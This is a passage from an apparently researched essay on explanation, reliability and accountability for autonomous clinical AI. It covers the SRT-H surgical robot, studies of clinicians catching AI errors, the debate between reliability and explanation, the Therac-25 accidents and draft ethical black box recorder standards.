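The researchers trained SRT-H on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, according to the *SRT-H* project page, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. The team tested the robot on eight new gallbladders removed from pigs. It completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each one, with people intervening only to load clips and change tools during pauses. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. Eight successes in a row are encouraging, but a robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6% chance of the same result.

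*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* claims that the language makes the robot's decisions interpretable. This is partly right, because SRT-H's instructions go into the lower network before it produces a movement, whereas a language model's stated reason may have no effect on its answer. The robot also responds to people's spoken commands, such as "grab the gallbladder head", which is good evidence that the words affect what it does. In one recorded case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and a correction from the planner made it clip only one. "The robot moved because the planner issued a correction" could be a faithful explanation of that movement.

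The instructions would also help an engineer find the component that failed. If the planner's instruction was to clip the left tube and the robot clipped the right one, the fault is in the lower network or the arm. If the robot followed the instruction but the left tube was the wrong one, the fault is in the planner.

However, the movements depend on the camera images as well as the words. An instruction to clip the left tube doesn't determine where along the tube the clip goes or how hard the other arm pulls meanwhile. The instruction names the movement without explaining those details. Engineers could find out how much the words contribute by changing the instruction and rerunning the system on the same recorded images, as they could with the duct label.

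The planner's corrections are also less accurate than its choices of next step. They matched the human annotators' labels only 70% of the time, compared with 97% for the next step. Many of the mismatches may have been harmless, since more than one correction can work and the robot finished every operation. Still, an investigator reading the corrections after an injury would probably find several that a surgeon would not have given, most of them unrelated to the injury.

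The instructions explain least about the choice of target, because "left tube" gives a position without identifying the body part. If a robot like SRT-H had clipped the common bile duct, its instructions might show only that the planner had called for a clip on the left tube. A surgeon who saw that instruction in time could check whether it was the right tube and stop the robot. But the instruction would not help a patient who later asked why the robot chose that duct, because an opaque network made the choice from five camera frames. To give a better answer, the developers would have to train the planner to name the duct as well as its position, then check that changing the name changed where the robot put the clip.

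## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a machine's errors

Hospitals put clinicians in charge of autonomous systems partly so that somebody can reject a bad decision. There is little good evidence so far that explanations help clinicians catch a program's mistakes, and researchers have mostly tested this on programs that give advice. An explanation ought to help because it gives the clinician something to check before the machine does any harm, such as which measurements set off an alarm or which tube a robot is about to clip.

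### What an experiment must measure

A proper test gives clinicians both correct and incorrect advice, shows explanations to only some of the clinicians, and measures how often each group accepts each kind of advice, not just overall accuracy.

Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, clinicians accept 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its incorrect advice. Explanations make the advice more persuasive, and these figures rise to 90% and 50%. If rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision and rejecting incorrect advice always leads to a right one, the number of correct decisions rises from 78 to 86, even though clinicians catch only five of the program's ten errors, down from six.

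The problem arose because these clinicians trusted the program too much, so asking whether they trusted it would not reveal that anything was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 relied on clinicians' own reports, and only six checked whether trust matched the system's performance. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

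### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from being misled by a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The survey included two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also got heat maps.

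*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted obviously irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have made the error easier for clinicians to catch.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

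| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11 points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. That is a little strong, since the data are also consistent with a recovery of 7 points, but a full recovery is very unlikely.

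To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to see that the bright patch was on bone, realise that this was irrelevant to pneumonia and give the prediction less weight. The results do not show which of these steps failed.

### Automation bias

Part of the harm may have come from *automation bias*, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) define in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* as the tendency to ignore contradictory information, or not to look for it, after accepting an AI's answer as correct.

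A doctor can follow a program's bad advice without showing automation bias. If the program is right nine times out of ten and the doctor seven, deferring to the program can be sensible, even though it will occasionally lead to a mistake. Automation bias begins when the doctor stops looking at evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

Clinicians do not reliably learn to catch an AI's errors by seeing results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The physicians in the study saw the AI's classification of each patient and what happened with or without a treatment, but nobody told them whether the system had been tested. The paper suggests that they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors.

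### Advice that changes the dose

Treatment decisions are harder to study than diagnoses because they often have no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor got no extra information, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the inputs that had most influenced it.

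The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose from what doctors prescribed unaided by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one, with standard deviations of 83 and 60. The vasopressor dose moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The AI clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation added nothing measurable. The paper does not give confidence intervals for these shifts. The experiment also could not show whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because the researchers did not vary whether the advice was good or bad.

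The experiment does show why satisfaction is a poor measure. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a manufacturer could collect excellent ratings for an explanation that had no effect on prescribing.

Several doctors complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. As Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge, one reason to use AI is that it can find patterns doctors miss, but an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern is likely to look wrong to a doctor. Doctors who judge advice by whether its explanation sounds plausible will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice that comes with a familiar reason.

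### Doctors who caught the errors

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) moved the sepsis task into a simulated hospital ward. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors examined a mannequin, read its charts and chose doses before seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made a third of them dangerous. They then asked whether the doctor would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to autonomous systems.

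The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the drugs.

Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show how the doctors would have done without them. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations did not alert them to the errors. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, but Nagendran and colleagues had too few participants to test that difference properly. The doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor noticeably more often after unsafe advice.

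The doctors probably caught the errors by comparing the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen. The unsafe doses were extreme enough to encourage suspicion, and Festor and colleagues accept that the study may therefore overstate how well doctors would stop such doses in practice. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively (on new patients as they arrived), which would have made them more suspicious.

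Another recent experiment found that doctors can resist poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases of a kind that their AI system handled badly. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. Those who got a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation prompted the physicians to reconsider the case. The experiment compared types of advice, not advice with and without an explanation, but it suggests that giving clinicians more room to reason may not lead to better decisions.

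### When explanations seem to help

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a small study of insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 patients three times: without AI, with the AI's recommended dose, and with the dose and an explanation. The explanation included scores for pairs of inputs as well as single ones, which avoids one weakness of ordinary SHAP scores.

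| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians' doses were significantly closer to the specialists' when they had the AI's advice with an explanation than when they had no AI, mainly because the four junior clinicians improved. But adding the explanation to the AI's recommended dose did not produce a statistically significant improvement over the dose alone. The clinicians also went through the three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

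He and colleagues then replaced the explanations in ten cases with scrambled ones without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. Because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, it is hard to tell how much worse the doses became. Still, the result suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations, and that those who could gain the most from good explanations are also the most easily misled by bad ones.

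A more basic problem with the insulin explanations is that they could hide the model's errors. After specialists reviewed early versions, engineers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation counted this as a reason for a lower dose. The team added a constraint that made it a reason for a higher dose, which changed the explanation but not the model that recommended the dose. If the model really had treated the rise in glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the constraint would have hidden a dangerous fault that the original explanation revealed. Doctors may prefer explanations that agree with medical knowledge, but a supervisor looking for errors needs to see where the model departs from it.

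Larger reviews are more positive than these experiments. Of the 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty that Strong and colleagues found, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. However, 22 reported that the format mattered, with some explanations adding mental effort or encouraging people to rely on the AI too much. The review also describes a study that varied whether the advice was correct and found that clinicians did better with explanations than without. This design suits the question, but the study's measure of success combined accepting correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice, and the review lists it among three studies in which reliance on the AI sometimes became excessive.

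Expertise seems to account for some of the difference between these results. Less experienced clinicians can learn more from an explanation but are less able to check it. Access to help may matter as much. In the simulated ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

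The type of explanation probably matters too. Heat maps and plain lists of inputs had no clear benefit, while the insulin explanations used terms clinicians already reason with. But the studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and how obvious the errors were, so it is too early to recommend one format. None of the studies shows that an explanation works when time is short. Strong and colleagues report that clinicians relied too much on AI under time pressure, among other conditions.

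### Supervising a robot that is already moving

Doctors took about 80 seconds over each case in the 2023 prescribing experiment and more than five minutes in the simulated ward. The surgeon in the bile duct case had a few seconds, so an explanation that took ten seconds to read would have come too late to prevent the injury.

When a program recommends a drug, a distracted doctor blocks bad advice by accident, because the patient does not get the drug if the doctor ignores the recommendation. A surgical robot carries on if the surgeon ignores it, so a distracted surgeon lets a bad action through. Kong and colleagues list "out-of-loop performance", in which a person who has been watching a machine is badly placed to take over, among the expected drawbacks of automation.

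Unnecessary stops would also be a much greater nuisance in surgery. SRT-H, the robot that worked on pig gallbladders, went through 17 steps per operation. A surgeon who stopped safe steps as often as the doctors in the simulated ward stopped safe recommendations would needlessly interrupt each operation about five times. Surgeons would presumably learn to stop the robot less often and then miss more real errors.

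The robot could give the surgeon more time by pausing before any step that is hard to undo. The experiments on advice would then apply much better, since the surgeon could compare the robot's choice of duct with their own. Having the surgeon identify the duct before the robot displays its label would help, because the doctors who caught the unsafe doses had already committed to an answer. But if the robot has to wait for approval before every clip, clipping is no longer an autonomous decision. As a compromise, the robot could pause only when the tissue is inflamed or the two ducts have similar scores, although this would not catch an error that the network made with high confidence.

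None of the experiments described here involved a surgeon supervising a moving robot. A useful experiment could put surgeons in a simulator with a robot that labels ducts correctly for hours and then mislabels one. Half of the surgeons would see only the label, and the other half would also see a reason for it. The researchers would count how many surgeons in each group stopped the robot before it clipped the mislabeled duct, and how often each group stopped it when nothing was wrong.

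## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

Explanations have done little to help clinicians catch a machine's errors, so a hospital might reasonably stop asking for them and buy whichever machine injures the fewest patients. Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether that would be enough. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

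### The argument for requiring explanation

The argument against relying on a good record alone has three premises.

1. Somebody has to answer for a clinical decision and must be able to justify relying on the machine that made it.
2. To justify relying on it for a particular patient, that person needs reasons that concern that patient.
3. An opaque model does not supply such reasons.
4. So an opaque model should not make clinical decisions alone.

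Almost everyone accepts that someone must be able to justify relying on an autonomous clinical system. The disagreement is mostly about whether the reasons must concern the individual patient and whether they must come from the model.

The word "alone" matters in the conclusion because a clinician who receives advice from an opaque program may have independent reasons to accept it, such as a blood test or a physical examination. If a robot clips a duct without waiting for anyone, the clinician has no chance to consider such reasons first. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* goes further, arguing that physicians must be able to explain their diagnoses and treatments, so even following an opaque program's advice without understanding it makes their care worse.

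### Drugs that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has never required explanations. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, although nobody is sure how it works. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concluded that hospitals should test a machine's accuracy at a specific task and use it only for that task, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

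Blackman and Veerapen largely agree and add that patients often go without explanations too. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

The comparison with drugs is a good answer to the claim that doctors must understand the mechanism of everything they use, but it is weaker when a machine makes the choice. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain how it works but can explain why they chose it: the patient has bipolar disorder, their kidneys are healthy and another drug has failed. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who makes roughly this point. An autonomous prescribing program replaces the doctor, not the drug. If the program is opaque, nobody can say why this patient got lithium rather than another drug, however good the trials of lithium were.

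London could correctly answer that a trial of the program itself would test its choices as well as the drugs. A favorable result would be good evidence that patients do better on average when the program chooses. Whether it also justifies the choice for one patient depends on how closely that patient resembles the people in the trial.

### Trust in a reliable process

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply this view to medical AI, arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output if there is good evidence, from outside the algorithm, that it is reliable.

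Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot remove the need for evidence of reliability. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first program's diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Adding a third program would raise the same problem. Their argument holds for most post hoc methods, but not for a short list of rules that a person can read directly.

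*The epistemic cost of opacity* objects that a doctor who correctly follows a reliable opaque system has been lucky and does not *know* the diagnosis, because from the doctor's point of view it could easily have been wrong. This standard is too high for medicine. Doctors rightly treat suspected meningitis before the laboratory confirms it. An injured patient can fairly ask whether the decision was reasonable given the odds at the time.

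A program's reliability can change after it has been proven, however. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that learns to expect serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still diagnoses serious cancer in doubtful cases from that area. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused trouble, and the patients do well, so nothing looks wrong. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake. They also point out that aspirin's mechanism stayed the same while nobody understood it, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Locking the program would prevent that, but it would not prevent the error in the factory example, which arose because the patients changed.

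Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that reliability is enough to justify an action. They think a physician still has to deliberate about what to do with a reliable result. An autonomous system acts without this deliberation, so the hospital has to decide in advance which patients and which actions to leave to the system.

A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in value judgements about how much pain is worth accepting for a longer life, and Véliz and colleagues worry that neither the doctor nor the patient could detect them. A trial might prove that the program lengthens lives without showing that this patient would accept the added pain. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns of a return to paternalism, in which the patient's own judgement counts for little. Developers could avoid much of this problem without explaining the model's inner workings, by disclosing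 what they trained it to achieve and letting patients state their preferences before it makes a recommendation.

### Explanations that reassure falsely

Also in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should put thorough validation first. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that people still often rely on these methods to restore confidence in a model. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

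If post hoc explanations fail for individual patients, that is a good reason to reject those explanations, but it does not show that reliability is enough. The failure would also support the premise that an opaque model supplies no reasons about individual patients.

The main weakness of the argument for requiring explanation is that reasons to trust a robot with a particular patient can come from outside its model. Suppose the hospital knows that its gallbladder robot clips the wrong duct in one in 900 patients with healthy tissue. This patient's tissue is healthy, the camera is the type used in testing, and the network gave the two ducts very different scores. The surgeon can use these facts as reasons to let the robot operate without knowing how the network recognises a duct, although they would not explain an error if the robot made one.

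### Doctors who cannot give their real reasons

Doctors cannot always explain their decisions either. An experienced surgeon may recognise a duct at once and be unable to say how, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may have had little to do with the decision. London thinks it is inconsistent to accept this from doctors but not from a more accurate machine.

Unlike a machine, a doctor can be questioned. Even a surgeon who cannot say how they recognised a duct can say that blood was blocking the view, or that they had slept for only three hours. A review committee can check those answers against the video and the staff rota. This is a better reason to treat doctors differently than the fact that they can face sanctions, because the people who built or deployed the machine can face sanctions too.

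Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) point out in *Percentages and reasons* that a physician usually knows whether they are alert, whether the images look unfamiliar and whether the case is a textbook one. Physicians can use this knowledge before they decide, but they have no comparable sense of which cases are difficult for an AI. Herrmann and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover and gave that label a probability of 99%. In a hospital, a new camera or a different contrast agent could cause an equally strange error, with nothing visibly wrong in the image. *Trustworthy AI* argues that because of such errors, reliability in a machine should not carry the same weight as reliability in a person.

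Every copy of a network has the same blind spots, whereas surgeons' blind spots vary. An unusual error can recur in every hospital that bought the robot, although the manufacturer can also correct it everywhere at once. A hospital has no good reason to demand a fuller account of a machine's decisions than any doctor could give of their own. But if a robot and a surgeon have the same injury rate, the surgeon will usually be easier to supervise.

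### What percentages leave out

Herrmann and colleagues consider an AI that is right in 95% of cases and a physician who is right in 85%. When the two disagree, the physician knows the reasons for their own judgment but knows only the accuracy rate of the AI. The AI and the physician also make different kinds of mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the physician has no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

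If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no and the accuracy percentages hold for patients like this one, the AI must be right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements. A physician should therefore follow it unless they have relevant information that never reached the AI, such as a smell or a lump, in which case they should overrule it. The percentages can't identify the other cases in which the AI is wrong.

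Herrmann and colleagues doubt that explanations would do this either. If a heat map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the AI may have made a strange error or found a sign of disease that nobody knew about, and the physician cannot tell which. When a program recommends a stitching pattern for a valve during open-heart surgery, the surgeon hardly has time to consider an explanation. Herrmann and colleagues therefore question whether the physician should always bear the final responsibility, and suggest that manufacturers and institutions should carry more of it in some settings.

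Blackman and Veerapen accept opaque tools when a clinician weighs the output alongside other considerations, but reject opaque systems that decide alone, partly because patients could not understand or appeal against the decisions. Clinicians seem to share this view. In *Building a house without foundations?*, a set of interviews with intensive care staff in 24 countries, most participants cared far more about evidence that a system was safe and helpful than about explanations, but many thought responsibility would become very problematic if AI changed a patient's care independently.

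Drawing the line at autonomy assumes that a clinician who reviews opaque advice will catch the errors, yet Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. An appeal also does not always require the machine's reasons, since a doctor can review a prescription request afresh if an opaque program wrongly refuses to renew it. After a robot has clipped the wrong duct, an appeal comes too late even if the model is fully interpretable. A hospital should therefore consider whether someone could notice and reverse a mistake in time, and demand much stronger evidence of reliability when nobody could.

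### Two robots

Two hypothetical robots illustrate the choice between reliability and explanation. Robot A injures 50 of every 10,000 patients, and nobody can explain its decisions. Robot B injures 200 of every 10,000, and engineers can explain every decision it makes. The injuries are equally severe. Both figures come from ordinary use in many hospitals, so B's figure already reflects any mistakes that surgeons caught using its explanations.

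A patient choosing before the operation should prefer system A, which has a 0.5% risk of injury, to system B, which has a 2% risk. B's explanations would be worth something to the 200 people it injured out of 10,000. But if A had operated on the same 10,000 patients, at least 150 of those 200 would not have been injured.

To justify 150 more injuries, B's explanations would have to prevent at least as much harm somewhere else. They might do this by helping engineers improve B. Suppose each robot performs 10,000 operations a year, B's injuries halve every year and A's stay at 50. B's total injuries would fall below A's only in the eighth year. A's manufacturer would presumably improve A in the meantime, and B's engineers could learn a lot from simulations without operating on anyone.

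Fairness is another possible reason to require explanations. If most of the injuries A caused were to patients from one ethnic group, the hospital would have to act, but it could discover this by counting the injuries in each group, without explaining any of A's decisions.

The size of the gap matters as well. If B injured 55 patients instead of 200, its explanations would have to prevent only five injuries to make up the difference, and a hospital could reasonably choose it. Blackman and Veerapen argue that insisting on explainable systems can never improve the best available performance, since the best explainable system would still be available without the restriction. That is true, but the restriction may not lower performance either, and hospitals choose from a handful of products, not from every possible algorithm.

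Robot A might still be the wrong choice for some patients, because 50 in 10,000 is an average. In this example, 1,000 of the patients have badly inflamed gallbladders.

| | Injuries with A | Injuries with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with inflamed tissue | 40 | 30 |
| 9,000 other patients | 10 | 170 |
| All 10,000 | 50 | 200 |

A hospital that used robot B for inflamed gallbladders and robot A for the rest would injure 40 patients, fewer than with either robot alone. The hospital would need only more detailed counts to work this out. The method stops working when the groups become too small, since a patient with very rare anatomy may resemble only three people in the data.

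### If robot A's figure comes from one hospital

The choice is harder if all of A's 10,000 patients were at a single hospital. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the low figure, because the 95% interval around 50 injuries runs from about 37 to 66. But that interval accounts only for chance, and the hospital may have unusually good cameras or send its most difficult patients elsewhere.

At a second hospital, A would remain safer than B unless A's injury rate quadrupled, which could happen. Blackman and Veerapen quote a description of a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. That failure was fairly safe because an ungradable image gets no diagnosis, but a robot that mislabelled ducts in poor light might carry on and clip the wrong one.

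The second hospital should not simply buy B, because that would mean accepting a known 2% risk to avoid the possibility that A is just as bad. It could start by having a surgeon confirm each duct before A clips it, and count how often A would have injured someone. If A's true rate there were 2%, the chance of 150 operations without such an error would be about 5%. Until the hospital has that evidence, A should not clip anything without a surgeon's confirmation.

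Explanations are most valuable in this situation. An engineer who knew that A relied on reflections from the tissue could predict trouble under different lights before the robot reached the new hospital. Even a partial explanation like this could prevent injuries that no one would have predicted from the first hospital's figures.

### Which duties reliability can discharge

Evidence of reliability is enough for some of the duties that come with an autonomous clinical system and nearly useless for others.

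| Duty | What evidence of reliability can do |
|---|---|
| Justify using the system at all | Enough, if it comes from similar patients and hospitals and the alternatives are no safer |
| Justify using it on this patient | Enough if similar patients have done well, but weak for rare cases |
| Inform the patient before consent | Gives the risk, but the patient must also know that a machine will decide and what the alternatives are |
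| Justify what the system aims for | Not enough, because the people who chose the aim must defend it |
| Justify continuing to use it | Enough only while the hospital keeps measuring |
| Prevent the same error in future | Shows whether a repair worked, but not what to repair |
| Tell an injured patient what went wrong | Not enough |

The argument for requiring explanation therefore does not hold in every case. A hospital can justify letting an opaque robot operate on a patient if there is good evidence that the robot is reliable for similar patients and nothing safer is available.

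The hospital still owes an explanation to the patients the robot injures. It can tell them that robot A was the safest choice, but that was also true for the 9,950 patients who were not harmed, so it does not explain the injury. To find out whether glare on the camera, unusual anatomy or a faulty software update caused the injury, investigators need a record of what the robot sensed and did during that operation.

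## Flight recorders for clinical robots and logs for clinical software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its software set up and monitored the treatment, but the machine was not autonomous, because an operator typed in each prescription and switched on the beam. When patients complained of burns, nobody could work out from the machine's records what it had done.

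Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The best-documented ones happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and changed the entry to "e". The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. Simulations later suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

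Two engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. The fault appeared only when someone corrected the prescription quickly. One part of the program then kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the equipment into position for electrons. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them how fast to type.

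According to Leveson and Turner, the Therac-25's operator could print the screen or the machine's settings, and a routine called Snapshot saved a few preselected values at the end of each treatment. A timed log of keystrokes and equipment positions would have been far more useful, and might have exposed the fault before the second patient's treatment. A log of the displayed dose would have been misleading, because it would have shown an underdose. The exact doses are still unknown, because machines at different clinics delivered very different amounts when physicists simulated the fault.

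### What aircraft recorders store

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. The first ones stored the time, navigation data and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings and the condition of individual components, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022).

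After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent government agency, reads the recorder to look for causes and leaves liability to the courts. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, were "never officially investigated". A recorder in a surgical robot would be much less useful if only the manufacturer and the hospital's lawyers read it.

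### The case for an ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. Their main argument comes down to this:

1. Robots will sometimes cause accidents.
2. To hold anyone accountable for an accident, investigators have to discover how and why the robot caused it.
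3. They cannot discover this without a continuous record of what the robot sensed and of its internal state.
4. So robots should carry a device that keeps such a record.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is true of many questions, but not all. For example, the company that set the gallbladder robot's stopping threshold at 0.70 can explain that choice without any record of the operation.

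The third premise is a little too strong. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* quotes Winfield as saying that without a data log it would be "more or less impossible" to tell what had happened. Hager worked it out in Tyler without one, but he had an operator with a good memory and a fault that he could trigger at will. An investigator of the bile duct injury would have neither, because the surgeon did not make the robot's decisions and so cannot remember them, and nobody can recreate the patient's inflamed tissue. The premise is therefore more plausible for autonomous systems than for earlier machines.

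Winfield and Jirotka also argue that robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency that a recorder provides. Aviation supports this prediction only indirectly. Most passengers have never seen data from a flight recorder. They presumably trust airliners because crashes are rare, and recorders help prevent crashes only if somebody acts on the data.

Even a good recorder would not give investigators everything they need. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who worked on a later project to design and test ethical black boxes, describe the data as one part of a wider investigation. In the bile duct case, investigators would also interview the surgeon and find out why the hospital had selected this patient for the robot.

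### The 2022 draft standard

By 2022 the project had tested model recorders on two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard for social robots (robots designed to interact with people). A surgical robot would need a different standard, but the draft shows what a common format involves.

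The recorder holds one "meta data" record, which names the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and one "data data" record, which gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest "robot data" records first.

Each robot data record must include its size, the date, the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the contents. The other fields are optional and include each motor's target and actual positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera frames, and commands from the user. Another field records the robot's decision as a code and, if the manufacturer wants, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the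 reason "obstacle detected".

The robot's version number is optional too, which would be a mistake in medicine. Without it, investigators might test the wrong software if the hospital had installed an update the day after an injury.

The suggested timing is much too slow for surgery. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera frames every ten, and logs commands as they occur. A surgical robot that makes ten decisions a second would make 20 between motor records. The label on the common bile duct was on the monitor for several seconds, so the recorder might not have saved any image of the duct from that time.

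Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. This conflicts with the draft's suggestion that a robot could use its recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read its own recorder, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An investigator can avoid the conflict by working from a copy of the data.

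Security is the draft's weakest part. The draft defines an ethical black box as a system for "securely recording" data, but the only protection it specifies is a non-cryptographic checksum. This would reveal accidental damage to a file, but a manufacturer's employee could still change the robot's score for the duct and calculate a new checksum to match.

A better design would include in each record a cryptographic code calculated from the previous record, so that changing one record would invalidate every later one. Somebody with access to the whole file could still recalculate all the codes. To make that detectable, the recorder could send the latest code to the hospital and an outside body at the end of each operation. Both could later tell whether anyone had altered the file, without needing to see the patient's data.

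### Levels of transparency for investigators

A separate standard from the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, grades how much help a system gives to different groups of people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft version. The draft's levels for accident investigators follow, in the simplified form that the paper gives for robots. Each level includes the requirements of the lower levels.

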